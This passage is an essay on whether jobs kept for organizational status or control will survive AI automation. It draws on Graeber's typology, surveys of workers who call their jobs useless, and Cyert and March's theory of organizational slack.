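# Whether jobs kept for organizational politics will resist AI automation

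## What it means to keep a job for political reasons

Large organizations employ some people whose work they could do without, partly because a big staff makes its boss look important. Michael Dorf (2018), in *Job-Shaming, Bullshit Jobs, and Lawyers*, illustrates this with an invented university post, the assistant to an Associate Vice Provost for Development of Interdisciplinary Research. In his example, the Vice Provost gets deputies because an important person must have a substantial staff, and each deputy gets an assistant, needed or not. Some of these people shop online for much of the day. Others invent work, so professors across the university have to interrupt their research to write semi-annual reports on how much they collaborate. The assistant sends back reports when the form is filled in incorrectly.

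Suppose artificial intelligence (AI) can do everything in the assistant's job description: managing a calendar and a mailbox, booking rooms and checking those reports. The Associate Vice Provost may keep the assistant anyway, because a person at a desk outside the door makes the office look more senior to visitors, and software does not. Or the university may realize that it never needed a separate person for the calendar, and abolish the post without installing any software. A forecaster who asks only whether AI can do the tasks will give the same answer in both cases.

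Writers disagree about what to expect. In the New York Times article *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?*, Emma Goldberg named the executive assistant as an obvious candidate for automation. Steve Sammartino (2026), in *Bullshit Jobs Meet Better Machines*, drew the opposite lesson from a career in brand management. He argued that a huge number of jobs are already unnecessary, so whether AI can do them is irrelevant.

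"Politics" here means politics inside an organization. A job is kept for political reasons if cutting it would not lower the employer's output and it survives because it serves someone's status, control or coalition. Output is whatever the organization delivers and gets paid for. A coalition is the managers, staff, owners and others whose continued support the organization needs and who bargain over its goals and money.

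### Jobs, tasks and displacement

A task is one piece of work with a checkable result, such as answering a letter. A job is a set of tasks that an employer gives to one person, together with a title, a salary and a place in the hierarchy. Discussions of automation tend to leave out the title and the place in the hierarchy, which are most of the reason for the assistant's job. A task is technically feasible for AI when a system can do it to an acceptable standard. Displacement is the loss of jobs because machines do their work. It does not include changes to the tasks within a job that continues.

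AI does sometimes replace a worker outright. Goldberg describes Kelly Eden, a writer who drafted emails for the owner of a chocolate company at 50 cents a word until he called to say that he would use ChatGPT instead. He wanted only the emails, so once a machine could write them, he had no reason to keep paying her.

For most employees, AI being able to do a task is not enough to eliminate the job. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, attributes the wide spread of job forecasts to several hard-to-predict factors, including the speed of AI progress, the pace at which AI spreads through the economy, and the ability of firms and workers to adapt. The USC Center for Effective Organizations' *AI Trends, Tribulations and Transformations* (2026) is harsher about the forecasters. It says most of them assume that firms can split work cleanly into tasks, automate each in isolation, and turn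 the result directly into headcount cuts.

Automating tasks can fail to eliminate a job for a reason unrelated to politics, which is that firms buy bundles of tasks rather than isolated ones, as Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues. According to the Centre for British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, doing certain tasks together makes each of them more productive, and whether AI displaces the worker depends on whether that advantage outweighs the gain from automating any single task. For example, an assistant who sat through a meeting writes better minutes and also knows whom to follow up with afterwards. Noahpinion's newsletter post *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* concludes that AI has so far replaced tasks and not jobs, and quotes a study that ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT. That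 period ended in late 2024, before AI agents could take on long stretches of office work, so the result is weak evidence about the present.

Both bundling and politics would lead an employer to keep a job after its tasks are automated. The employer keeps a bundled job because output would fall without it, which is not true of a political job. An office job's survival therefore does not prove that it is political unless bundling has been ruled out.

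### Graeber's five types

Most of the vocabulary for useless employment comes from the anthropologist David Graeber (2018), in *Bullshit Jobs*, a book that grew out of a 2013 magazine essay. A bullshit job, in Graeber's sense, is paid work so "completely pointless, unnecessary or pernicious" that even the person doing it cannot justify its existence, but has to pretend otherwise as a condition of employment. Christopher Pollard, in Sapiens' *Revisiting the Spiritual Violence of BS Jobs*, counts more than 250 first-hand testimonies behind the book and calls it groundwork for a theory more than a finished one. Graeber sorted the jobs into five types:

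- Flunkies make a superior look or feel important. Dorf's assistant is one.
- Goons exist because rivals have them. If a competitor employs a top law firm, the company feels that it must too, and Graeber puts lobbyists, telemarketers and public relations staff in the same class.
- Duct tapers cope with the results of a fault that the organization finds harder to fix than to live with. Some IT staff spend their days repairing badly written code.
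- Box tickers produce paperwork to show that something has happened, and the paperwork comes to matter more than the thing. A care home hired "Betsy" to coordinate leisure activities, and she spent so long surveying residents about the entertainment they wanted that she had no time to entertain them.
- Taskmasters supervise people who need no supervision, or think up work for them.

Flunkies and taskmasters are the types that fit the definition of a job kept for political reasons. They affect rank and control inside the organization, and the employer would deliver as much without them. Each case still needs checking, though. Pollard retells Graeber's story of a small publisher that hired a receptionist so that people would take it for a real company, even though its phone rang perhaps once a day. If her presence made authors and booksellers trust the firm more, she earned her wage.

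Goons are different because they are useful to the firms that employ them. Dorf, who trains lawyers, objected strongly to finding corporate lawyers on the list. He argued that a lawyer whom a firm needs only because other firms have lawyers is still worth having to that firm, much as a town needs police only because some people commit crimes. Graeber dislikes such work because of its effect on everyone else. Adair Turner (2018), a former chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, thought this was the deeper problem, since more and more economic activity only redistributes income. Many box tickers are also useful to their employers, because a regulator or a customer may demand the paperwork and the employer would lose business without it. None of this gives the jobs political protection, because a company that can get the same legal defence or compliance file from a machine at a tenth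 of the price has an ordinary commercial reason to do so.

Duct tapers fall in between. If the person leaves, output drops, at least until someone fixes the underlying fault. But The Third Bit's *Bullshit Jobs and Parkinson's Law* adds that the fault may persist because fixing it would eliminate somebody's job or force a change that nobody is willing to make. In that case, AI may be able to write the fix, and the obstacle is whoever has to approve it.

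Graeber's definition lets workers judge whether their own jobs are pointless, and they can be wrong. A reply in the Economist to his original essay compared office work to an assembly line, on the grounds that many people in a complicated business handle one small step far from the finished product, and that step looks meaningless to them. Graeber quotes the reply at length and rejects it. Dorf thought workers are almost certainly right about the narrow class of receptionists who are there to impress, but that their testimony is much weaker evidence about lawyers.

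Taskmasters are especially easy for their subordinates to misjudge. In 2009, Google ran an internal study called Project Oxygen, and the engineers behind it expected to find that management was overhead. According to The Third Bit, they found that the teams with the best managers performed significantly better. When Google tried removing layers of management, engineers asked for their managers back, partly because they needed someone to deal with other teams. This doesn't prove that every layer of management helps, but a subordinate's claim that the boss does nothing is poor evidence that the job is useless.

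### Three questions about one job

The Economist's *Are you stuck in a “bullshit job”?*, a column on Graeber's book, criticized the definition for combining two categories of work. Predicting what AI will do to a job requires separate answers to three questions: whether the job benefits society, whether it adds to the employer's output, and whether someone with power inside the organization gains from the post itself, beyond any output.

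| Job | Benefits society? | Adds to employer's output? | Gives someone powerful inside a gain of their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to the associate vice provost | No | No | Yes, a visible mark of rank |
| Coca-Cola truck driver | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Compensation clerk whose firm wants mistakes | No | Yes, in fees | No |
| Able manager of an engineering team | Presumably | Yes | Yes, a bigger department for the manager's own boss |
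| Brand manager without a budget | No | No, for now | Not obviously |

The driver is Dorf's example. The sugary drinks the driver delivers do a good deal of harm, but Coca-Cola does need someone to deliver them. The clerk comes from Graeber's book. "Elliot" worked for a large accountancy firm that a bank had hired to compensate customers after a British insurance scandal. The bank paid by the case, and Elliot reported that the firm deliberately trained its staff badly so that they would have to redo cases and the contract would last longer. This was an extremely wasteful use of human effort, but it was profitable.

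Sammartino, the brand manager, lost his marketing budget several times when his company needed to meet its profit target for the year. For months he ran reports that did not matter, went to meetings and surfed the web while earning well over $100,000. This happened at two of the four companies he worked for. Temporary idleness does not make a job political, and he mentions no one who fought to keep him. The company could afford him and may have wanted him back at work when the money returned, which makes him an example of organizational slack, meaning resources beyond what an organization needs to keep its members and produce its output.

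Surveys of pointless work mostly ask workers whether their jobs benefit society, and count a job as socially useless if its holder says it does not. The driver and the clerk might both be counted, though their employers would miss them immediately.

### The argument that political jobs will resist AI

Set out in steps, the case that Sammartino and others make runs as follows:

1. Jobs kept for political reasons are numerous.
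2. Their purpose is not the employer's output. They give a manager rank, control or allies.
3. A machine that supplies output therefore does not supply what these jobs are for, and does not replace them.
4. The people who benefit from the jobs have the power to defend them.
5. So forecasts that infer displacement from technical feasibility overstate it.

The claim about numbers has the weakest support. Goldberg cites an estimate by the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent that a quarter of workers in rich countries see their jobs as potentially pointless, but those workers were judging whether their jobs are useful to society. Sammartino cites an estimate that 34–43% of the workforce were in essential industries during the pandemic, and treats the rest as optional. But a shampoo company might have struggled without new advertisements for a year, even though society could manage without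 them.

Step 3 is convincing for a post that exists for display, but weaker where the patron wants actual help. In *Escape Velocity from Bullshit Jobs*, Zvi Mowshowitz imagines an office worker who sends emails, makes calls and takes meetings "to support inter-managerial struggles". The employer gains nothing from this work, but the manager gets memos and intelligence. AI can draft a memo for a budget fight as well as it can draft any other memo, so a manager who mainly wanted the memos could let the person go. Brad Wang, an engineer whom Goldberg interviewed, spent 15 months at Google on a project that his superiors continued although they knew it would never launch. As far as Wang could tell, such code served only to get bosses promoted. He knew that machines could write much of it, but doubted that automation could solve the problem, because "these jobs exist on selling a vision".

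The most telling case for the claim that patrons can defend such jobs comes from a bank employee whom Graeber calls Simon. Simon's work was to find weaknesses in the bank's internal processes, and he wrote a program that solved a critical security problem. He presented it to an executive and the executive's 25 consultants. As the meeting turned hostile, Simon slowly realized that the program did everything the consultants did by hand, at 5% of what they cost. The bank did not adopt it. Simon said the bank never acted on any of his other recommendations either, because each would have eliminated jobs that served only to give an executive a sense of power. This is one anonymous man's account of why his own proposals failed, and the executive might have told it differently. But if Simon understood the meeting correctly, the bank rejected a cheap, working program only for political reasons.

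The story also complicates the definition, because the bank needed people to do that security work until the program existed. Graeber noticed that such jobs may not begin as flunky jobs but end up "maintained as such". If so, AI could create more political jobs, since a productive job becomes political when a machine can do the work and a manager blocks it to keep the staff. Compact's *AI Might Not Steal Your Bullshit Job* goes further and calls bullshit jobs "a response to automation".

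### The argument that they are easier to cut

The opposite argument is that an employer can abolish a job that produces nothing without first finding a substitute. A hospital cannot dismiss its nurses until something else can do the nursing, so the limits of the technology protect them. But the university could close the post of Dorf's assistant tomorrow, without any AI, and lose only the reports. The assistant's job depends on the patron, who may retire, lose a budget fight or get a new boss who scrutinizes headcount.

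Simon thought that 80% of his bank's 60,000 staff were unnecessary, because either a program could do their jobs or nobody needed the jobs in the first place. His estimate shows how easily these two situations can be confused. Only the first group's jobs depend on whether the bank adopts a program. The bank could have dismissed the second group years earlier without one.

Patrons may also change their minds about what impresses people. In *Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work* (Seth's Blog, 2026), Seth Godin predicts that bullshit jobs will disappear because "more status will be earned by having a smaller workforce, not a larger one." Godin offers no data, but if he is right, managers who once hired to look important will use the power that step 4 relies on to dismiss people for the same reason.

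Sammartino unintentionally gives some support to this. He thinks companies that announce layoffs due to AI mostly want to justify cost cuts, look innovative and raise their share price. He offers this as a reason not to panic, since the jobs "will pop up somewhere else". But the people dismissed have still lost their jobs, and their employer used AI as the justification even though it did none of their work. This is not displacement under the strict definition, but a count based on company announcements would record it as such. A forecaster who had started from technical feasibility could then appear to have been right about the assistant, even though no machine had taken over any work the university needed.

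## How many workers say their jobs are pointless

In 2015, pollsters and researchers ran five surveys that asked workers whether their jobs were of any use, and the share who said no ranged from about 5% to 37%. Graeber relied on the highest figure. The surveys measured socially useless jobs, so even an accurate figure would not show how many jobs are kept for political reasons. The wide range also needs explaining before anyone draws a conclusion from the figures.

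The 37% comes from a YouGov poll. Earlier that year, someone had put up signs quoting Graeber's 2013 essay along London commuters' route to work, and YouGov wanted to know whether workers agreed with it. It asked working adults in Britain whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Half said yes, 37% said no and 13% were unsure. The sample was 840 people, according to the economist Thomas Coutrot in *‘Bullshit jobs’ and the search for meaning in work*. American workers were more positive, with 24% saying no and 63% saying yes in YouGov's *One quarter of Americans think their jobs are meaningless* (2015).

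In *Socially Useless Jobs*, Dur and van Lent got a much lower figure from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams in dozens of countries ask the same questions. In 2015, more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries said how much they agreed with the statement "My job is useful to society". 8% disagreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and close to 75% agreed.

The lowest figure comes from *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2021), which used the European Working Conditions Survey. The survey's interviewers visit people at home and ask how often they have "the feeling of doing useful work". Of 29,784 employees in the European Union, 4.8% answered "rarely" or "never".

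Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, analysed an online survey of 1,811 working adults in the United States and found that about 19% considered their jobs socially useless. A French survey and a British survey gave results close to the European one. Dares, the French labour ministry's statistics office, ran the French survey in 2016, and Coutrot reports its results. Zhou, Davies and colleagues report the British survey, with interviews from 2023 and 2024, in *What Makes Work Meaningful?*

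| Source | What workers responded to | Who answered | Answer counted as "useless" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | Whether the job is making a meaningful contribution to the world | 840 workers | No | 37% |
| YouGov, US, 2015 | The same | American workers | No | 24% |
| Walo, US, 2015 | How often work gives "the feeling of doing useful work" and of "making a positive impact on community and society" | 1,811 workers | Rarely or never | 19% |
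| Dur and van Lent, 37 countries, 2015 | "My job is useful to society" | Over 27,000 workers | Disagree or strongly disagree | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, EU, 2015 | "You have the feeling of doing useful work" | 29,784 employees | Rarely or never | 4.8% |
| Coutrot, France, 2016 | How often workers feel that they are doing something for the benefit of others | 24,000 workers | Never | 5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, UK, 2023–24 | "You have the feeling of doing useful work" | 5,465 workers | Rarely or never | 5% |

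### How the wording moves the number

The effect of wording is easiest to see in Britain, where researchers have tried several versions and the results varied more than the jobs did. YouGov's version gave 37% in 2015, and a later YouGov poll of 5,889 people with much the same wording gave 33%, as reported in Big Issue's *Millions of Brits think their jobs are 'meaningless.'* The ISSP statement gave 10% for the UK, and Fabian Dekker got 9% with the statement "I doubt the importance of my work". The "useful work" question gave 5.6% for the UK and Ireland together in 2015, and about 5% for the UK in the newest survey.

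Part of the reason is that "the world" is a very high standard. Soffia and colleagues point out that a job might be useful to customers, a neighbourhood or a family without making a meaningful contribution to the world. A plumber in Leeds could reasonably answer "no" to YouGov's question and "always" to the European survey's.

The answer options matter about as much. Someone who feels useful on some days and useless on others has to choose one or the other in the YouGov poll, or say "don't know". The European survey offers "sometimes", and Soffia and colleagues count that answer as useful, which considerably lowers the share of workers counted as feeling useless. In the British survey with the same wording, three-quarters of workers felt useful always or most of the time and 5% rarely or never, which leaves about a fifth who said "sometimes". Adding that fifth to the 5% would mean that a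 quarter of British workers have doubts about their usefulness. Graeber's phrase "completely pointless", read strictly, would cover only the 1% who said "never".

People who quote these surveys often add the undecided to the total. Goldberg cited an estimate that a quarter of workers see their jobs as potentially pointless, which combines the 8% who disagreed with the ISSP statement and the 17% who took no position. But a shop assistant who neither agrees nor disagrees that selling shoes is useful to society has not called the job pointless. Graeber likewise added the 13% who told YouGov they were unsure. He then argued that useful jobs done in support of useless ones, such as cleaning a lobbyist's office, should also count, and concluded that more than half of all work could be eliminated. Soffia and colleagues object that this breaks his own rule that workers are the best judges of their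 jobs. The cleaner could have told the survey that the job was pointless, and a cleaner who did is already counted in the 37%.

The American figure of 19% is harder to explain. Walo combined the "useful work" question with one about having a positive impact on community and society, which is a harder standard to meet. The American survey was also online, and people may be more willing to call their job pointless on a web form than to an interviewer in person. They do seem uncomfortable admitting it in public. When Ginger Christ, a reporter for the trade publication HR Dive, asked her contacts on social media whether their jobs had meaning, nobody answered. But the newest British survey combined face-to-face and online answers and still found only 5%, so the wording, or a real difference between the countries, probably matters more than the interview method.

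The lower figures are better evidence about Graeber's claim as he stated it. YouGov's 37% includes many people who think their work is modestly useful, so it is not a sound estimate of how many jobs an economy could do without.

### Which workers call their jobs useless

If most socially useless jobs were flunky and taskmaster posts, the highest rates would be in offices. In the EU they are on building sites and factory floors. Soffia and colleagues ranked 37 occupations by the share of workers who rarely or never felt useful:

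- labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport: 15.2%
- assemblers: 11.8%
- refuse workers and similar elementary occupations: 9.7%
- cleaners and helpers: 8.1%
- general and keyboard clerks: 2.8%
- administrative and commercial managers: 2.5%
- chief executives, senior officials and legislators: 0.8%

For managers and professionals as a whole, the rate was 2.1%. The French data look similar. According to Coutrot, the occupations in which more than 10% of workers never felt they were benefiting others included machine workers, material handlers, domestic workers and cashiers. These jobs are strenuous, often insecure and badly paid, and very different from those of the people who wrote to Graeber.

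Hardly any of these jobs can be kept for organizational politics. Residents would notice within a week or two if refuse workers stopped coming, and no manager gains status from an extra labourer on a building site. If most people who call their work useless have jobs like these, the total is very weak evidence about political jobs, such as assistant to a vice provost.

Dur and van Lent found a more mixed group of occupations with the ISSP statement. More than 14% of sales, marketing and public relations professionals, finance managers, and sales agents and brokers called their jobs socially useless, as did close to 14% of machine operators, assemblers and manual labourers. Economists were also in the top 20. Neither middle nor top managers were more likely than other workers to call their jobs socially useless.

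In the private sector, 11% of workers called their jobs socially useless, compared with 3% in the public sector. The share was close to zero among firefighters, police officers, health workers and teachers, while government clerks were nearer to the average for all workers. Workers in idle government posts may be missing from the 3%, because the statement is about usefulness to society. Someone with very little to do in a health ministry may still believe that the ministry is useful.

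Before any adjustment, manual work had the highest rate in Walo's American data, as it did in the European data. The share of workers who called their work useless ranged from 4.6% in education and library work to 31.7% in transportation and moving goods, according to *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory* (Dolan, 2023). The office jobs on Graeber's list moved to the top only when Walo compared workers in similar conditions, which he did to address a rival explanation for why people say this.

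### Alienation, and Walo's reply

The rival explanation is alienation. Karl Marx argued that work under capitalism frustrates people's need to develop and use their abilities, whether or not the product is valuable. Workers who get no say, no respect and no time to do the job properly may therefore tell surveys that they feel useless, even when other people need what they do.

Soffia and colleagues tested this by comparing workers' answers about usefulness with nearly 60 other features of their jobs. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The strongest correlations were with having an immediate boss who "respects you as a person" (0.32), being able to apply one's own ideas (0.32) and having a boss who encourages one's development (0.30). Of the 13 features with a correlation above 0.2, six concerned the quality of management.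 The researchers concluded that bad managers and toxic workplaces can keep people in valuable jobs from seeing their own contribution.

The British survey had a similar result. Among workers with strong support from their managers, 44% always felt that they were doing useful work, compared with 19% of those with little support. Pay made almost no difference, and the best-paid third of workers were slightly less likely to feel useful than the worst-paid third.

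Coutrot reports that French cleaners, cashiers and security guards had rated the usefulness of their work low before the pandemic, but felt more appreciated once the public began to treat them as essential. People in the arts, whose venues the government had closed, rated their work less useful than before. Shops needed cashiers as much before the pandemic as during it, so at least some of the change came from how other people regarded the work.

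The alienation argument has two problems. A correlation of 0.32 leaves most of the difference between workers unexplained. The causation could also run the other way. If a vice provost hires an assistant for show, he may not bother to ask for her ideas or give her feedback, and she may correctly conclude that her boss does not respect her and that her job is useless. In a survey she would look like a case of alienation. Soffia and colleagues accept that data from a single point in time cannot show which way the causation runs.

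Walo responded by comparing workers with the same degree of routine, autonomy and quality of management to see whether their occupation still made a difference. People in business and finance and in sales were still more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless, according to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. The British Sociological Association, whose journal published the study, gives ratios of 1.9 for managers and 1.6 for office assistants. Law was the only occupation on Graeber's list for which Walo found no significant effect, which fits Dorf's defence of lawyers.

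The European and American findings conflict less than they seem to. Soffia and colleagues ranked occupations by unadjusted rates, and manual workers were the most likely to call their jobs pointless, partly because they have worse bosses and less freedom. Walo adjusted for working conditions and found that American managers feel less useful than conditions such as their autonomy would predict. The adjusted figures are better for explaining why people feel as they do, but the unadjusted figures are better for counting the jobs that workers call pointless, because they reflect the conditions people actually work in.

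Walo's results rule out the strongest version of the alienation argument, in which working conditions explain everything. But he told Dolan that his article "cannot prove that certain types of work are truly useless to society", and he confirmed that alienation matters too. The two largest effects are for sales and finance staff. They may well doubt that their products do anyone good, but their employers hire them because they bring in money rather than for political reasons. Only the smaller effects, for managers and office assistants, involve the kinds of job that someone might keep for rank or control.

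### Bad management, job protection and downturns

Dur and van Lent also looked for reasons why socially useless jobs exist. If they had found that such jobs are more common in badly run companies, that would have been some evidence for politics as a cause, because good management ought to make it harder to keep people for show.

Dur and van Lent compared the share of socially useless jobs in manufacturing with the average quality of manufacturing management in 14 countries and found no link. This is a weak test, because national averages hide nearly all the variation between companies, and manufacturing is not the first place one would look for surplus office staff. Soffia and colleagues, who had each worker's own view of the boss, did find a clear link.

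Strict employment law might also preserve useless jobs by forcing employers to keep people whose work has disappeared. Dur and van Lent compared 31 countries over several years and again found no correlation.

The best-supported explanation was labour hoarding, which means keeping more workers than necessary during a downturn so that they are available when business recovers. In data from 27 countries, the share of socially useless jobs was about half a percentage point higher when the economy was weaker by one standard deviation, a typical swing. Dur and van Lent called this significant, but chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 7% of the time (p = 0.071), which most economists would call borderline. Even if the link is real, hoarding is a commercial reason for keeping spare staff, closer to Sammartino's idle months as a brand manager than to a manager's fight to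 keep an entourage.

Coding errors may also have affected the last two tests, of job protection and of downturns. *Corrigendum* (Dur and van Lent, 2019), a later correction, reports that a reader, Joanna Syrda, found errors in the computer code. For the 1989 and 2005 surveys, the code had counted people who gave no answer as agreeing that their job was useful. Correcting this raises the share of socially useless jobs from 6% to 12% in 1989 and from 6% to 10% in 2005. All results using only the 2015 survey stand, including the 8%, the 17% and the comparison of management quality. The two tests used several survey years, and *Corrigendum* does not list them among the unaffected results. It also omits the regression comparing managers with other workers, which had used the wrong codes for managers in 1989 as well.

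The correction also weakens the case for hoarding. In the original paper, the share rose from 6% in 1989 to 10% in 1997 and fell back to 6% in 2005, and the authors thought it followed the business cycle. The corrected share was 12% in 1989, 10% in 1997 and 2005, and 8% in 2015, so it no longer rises and then falls.

The share of European workers who saw their jobs as useless fell from 7.2% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015, contrary to Graeber's claim that useless jobs had been increasing rapidly. (Soffia and colleagues write 7.8% for 2005 in their text, but their table and the underlying counts give 7.2%.) In the latest round, Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, conducted more than a year after ChatGPT launched, 85% of EU workers found their work useful always or most of the time. That figure measures the other end of the scale, so it can't extend the series, but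 it doesn't suggest that useless jobs are widespread.

### What the answers reveal about political jobs

The surveys in the table didn't measure whether the employer could do without the job or whether someone inside the organization gains from keeping it, so the answers can overstate or understate how many jobs are kept for organizational politics.

Employers need many of the people who call their jobs useless, such as refuse workers or an insurance salesman who thinks his customers would be better off without the policy.

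Conversely, the holder of a political job may not know that it is one. The assistant who checks the professors' reports on collaboration corrects the forms and sends them on, but she cannot see whether anyone above her reads them. She may also believe in interdisciplinary research and tell an interviewer that she always feels useful. The manager of a surplus department has even stronger reasons to believe in its work. Graeber's definition requires the holder to recognize that the job is pointless, so it leaves out everyone who is convinced otherwise, and their jobs may be the best defended.

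Coutrot thinks many jobs in reporting, standardization and monitoring seem pointless to the people who do them but help owners and senior managers keep control of the organization. Such a job is worth its cost if the monitoring reduces waste, but political if its only effect is that a department head feels in charge. Workers usually cannot tell which kind of job they have.

The answers also depend on what people talk about at work. Having elected staff representatives does not make jobs less useful, but Coutrot found that employees in workplaces with them were more critical of how useful their jobs were, perhaps because having representatives encourages people to think critically about their work.

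Soffia and colleagues found that British workers who felt useless scored 49 out of 100 on a standard measure of wellbeing, compared with 65 for other workers, though unhappy people may also underrate their work. These survey answers reflect a real problem in people's working lives, but they don't identify the jobs that an employer could abolish without loss.

The share of political jobs could be lower than the 5% survey result or higher than the 37% one. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, 100 of whom hold political jobs. If 20 of those 100 say they rarely feel useful, and so do 30 of the other 900 because they have bad bosses, the survey result is 5%. The result is also 5% if only 5 workers hold political jobs, all 5 say they rarely feel useful, and 45 others say so for other reasons. We could distinguish the two cases only by knowing who gave that answer and why.

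The breakdown by occupation provides a little of that information. The EU rate is only 2.1% among managers and professionals. Among clerical workers it is 4.8%, no more than the average for all employees. So either political jobs are fairly rare in these occupations, or most of the people in them don't see their jobs that way or won't admit it. Walo's ratios for American managers and office assistants are a reason not to dismiss the idea that such jobs are common, but they come from one fairly small survey. The surveys neither support nor refute the first step of Sammartino's argument, that these jobs are numerous.

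### Questions and audits that would come closer

In a better survey, researchers would ask workers about their employer instead of society, for example, "If nobody did your job for the next year, would your organization deliver less or lose money?" They could also ask who inside the organization would object if the post disappeared, and what that person would lose. The refuse worker and the insurance salesman would answer yes to the first question, so their jobs would no longer be counted as pointless. The assistant might still give the wrong answer, so the researchers would also need to ask the people who are supposed to use her work, and someone senior who does not depend on her boss.

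An audit could go further by observing what happens when a job is empty. When employees resign, retire or go on long leave, a large employer could choose at random which vacancies to leave unfilled, then compare what the departments deliver. It would have to count the extra hours of colleagues who took over the work, and wait long enough for delayed harm to appear. A security engineer's absence might make no difference for two years and then prove very expensive. If output held up, the auditors would look at who was pressing to fill the post. If nobody was, the job was probably just slack. If a manager was fighting hard to fill it, it would be a good candidate for a political job, though the manager might know of some benefit that the auditors failed to measure. Takeovers and recessions are rougher versions of the same test because the jobs left empty aren't chosen at random.

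In the questionnaire for its 2025 survey, ISSP (2024) repeated the statement "My job is useful to society" and added a question about how worried workers are that robots, computer programmes or AI will take over their own job within five years. Researchers will be able to check whether people who call their jobs useless worry more or less about automation than others do. ISSP also asks people who are out of work whether their last job was useful to society and why it ended. Researchers could then roughly compare how workers who were made redundant and those who left for other reasons rate the usefulness of their last jobs, although people may judge a job more harshly after losing it. The preliminary data are due in April 2027 and the final data in August 2027, according to *ISSP 2025*, a page from GESIS, the German archive that distributes them.

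## Spare staff as payment to a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) explains where an organization finds the money for jobs it doesn't need, and the theory implies that AI could leave the organization with more of that money. Cyert and March started from a less orderly picture of the firm than the simplest economic model, in which the owners want profit, everyone else follows instructions, and the firm cuts any job that adds nothing to output as soon as someone notices it.

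### How a coalition divides the money

Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes the starting point of Cyert and March's book: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." In a manufacturing company, for example, the sales director may want a wide range of products, the factory manager long runs of a few, and the owners dividends. None of them can run the company alone, so they bargain, and outsiders mistake the terms of the latest bargain for the company's goals. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing this kind of coalition than dealing with the outside world.

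Each member of the coalition needs some minimum in return for staying in the organization and cooperating. Cyert and March used the term "side payments" for what members get for their support, which may be money, personal treatment, authority or a say in policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The dean would presumably have to keep that promise by hiring, so the strategy professors would get new colleagues and perhaps a research centre with its own administrator.

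Many side payments inside organizations take the form of commitments about policy, although cash would often be simpler. Gibbons explains that people inside an organization often can't write enforceable contracts about its decisions. Salary rules may also limit cash payments. A university's salary scale can stop a provost from giving a vice provost another $50,000 a year, while a budget line for an assistant is easily approved.

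Slack is what remains after everyone has received the minimum:

slack = revenue − the total payments needed to keep the coalition together and produce the output

Caves and Krepps (1993) explain in *Fat* that a firm can use this surplus for further side payments, in money or in policy, or report it as extra profit, so spare posts are only one possible use.

Whether a post is political depends on what the patron would do without it. Suppose the vice provost would resign if he lost his assistant, and the university would raise less money as a result. The assistant is then in effect part of his salary, and the job isn't political under the definition used here, because cutting it would lower output. If he would complain but stay, the university is paying for the assistant out of slack. Nobody can be sure which is true until someone tries to cut the post, and the vice provost has good reason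 to threaten to resign even if he would stay.

Slack builds up in good years because revenue can rise quickly, while people take time to learn that they could demand more. Departments spend the difference on things like a second assistant or a project that nobody examines closely. When revenue falls, the organization can cut these and still pay everyone else enough to stay, so slack absorbs part of the shock whether or not anyone intended it to.

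### What AI does to the surplus

A small hypothetical company has revenue of 1,000. It needs six workers, each paid 100, to produce its output, and its owners insist on a profit of 200. That leaves 200, enough for two spare posts at 100 each. The company then pays 50 for an AI system that lets three workers produce what six did before.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI, after owners demand more |
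|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pay of the workers needed | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of AI | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Profit the owners insist on | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Slack | 200 | 450 | 50 |
| Spare posts the company can afford | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest staff it can afford | 8 | 7 | 3 |

AI more than doubles the slack, so the company can now afford four spare posts. The owners still get their 200 and the customers still get the same product, so neither has an obvious reason to complain.

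A forecaster who knows only that AI can do half of the productive work would predict three lost jobs. If the managers spend as much of the slack as they can on posts, the company loses only one of its eight jobs. If the owners then demand 600, only three jobs remain, so the company has lost five in total, although AI does the work of only three people.

The owners also have to claim more than the 250 that AI saves the company before there are fewer spare posts than at the start. If they take exactly 250, by raising their demand to 450, the slack returns to 200 and still pays for the original two. Other people may claim the savings instead. The slack would also return to 200 if rivals with the same system cut their prices and forced the company's revenue down to 750, or if the AI supplier raised its price to 300.

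This arithmetic gives the number of spare posts the company could pay for, but managers may prefer bonuses or a cash reserve. Their choice depends partly on how much they value having staff for its own sake and on how hard competitors and owners press them.

Who learns of the savings first also matters. Caves and Krepps describe an argument that the economist William Niskanen made about government bureaus and extended to any part of a firm funded by a central budget instead of its own profits. The central authority knows less than the bureau about how few staff an objective requires, so it has trouble refusing requests for more. Similarly, the head of an invoicing team will know well before the finance director does that AI has halved the team's work, and can meanwhile keep the spare staff busy with more thorough checks. If employees use AI without telling anyone, even the head of the team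 may not know, and the employees keep the spare time for themselves.

### Whether the spare posts are waste

Economists call a firm X-inefficient when it spends more than it has to, so that it produces less from its inputs than it could. Earlier economists had estimated the harm that monopolies and tariffs do by distorting prices, assuming that each firm makes the best use of its own workers and machines, and had found very small losses. One estimate of the loss from monopoly in the United States in 1929 was 0.07% of national product. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that the assumption was wrong and concealed a much larger loss from X-inefficiency.

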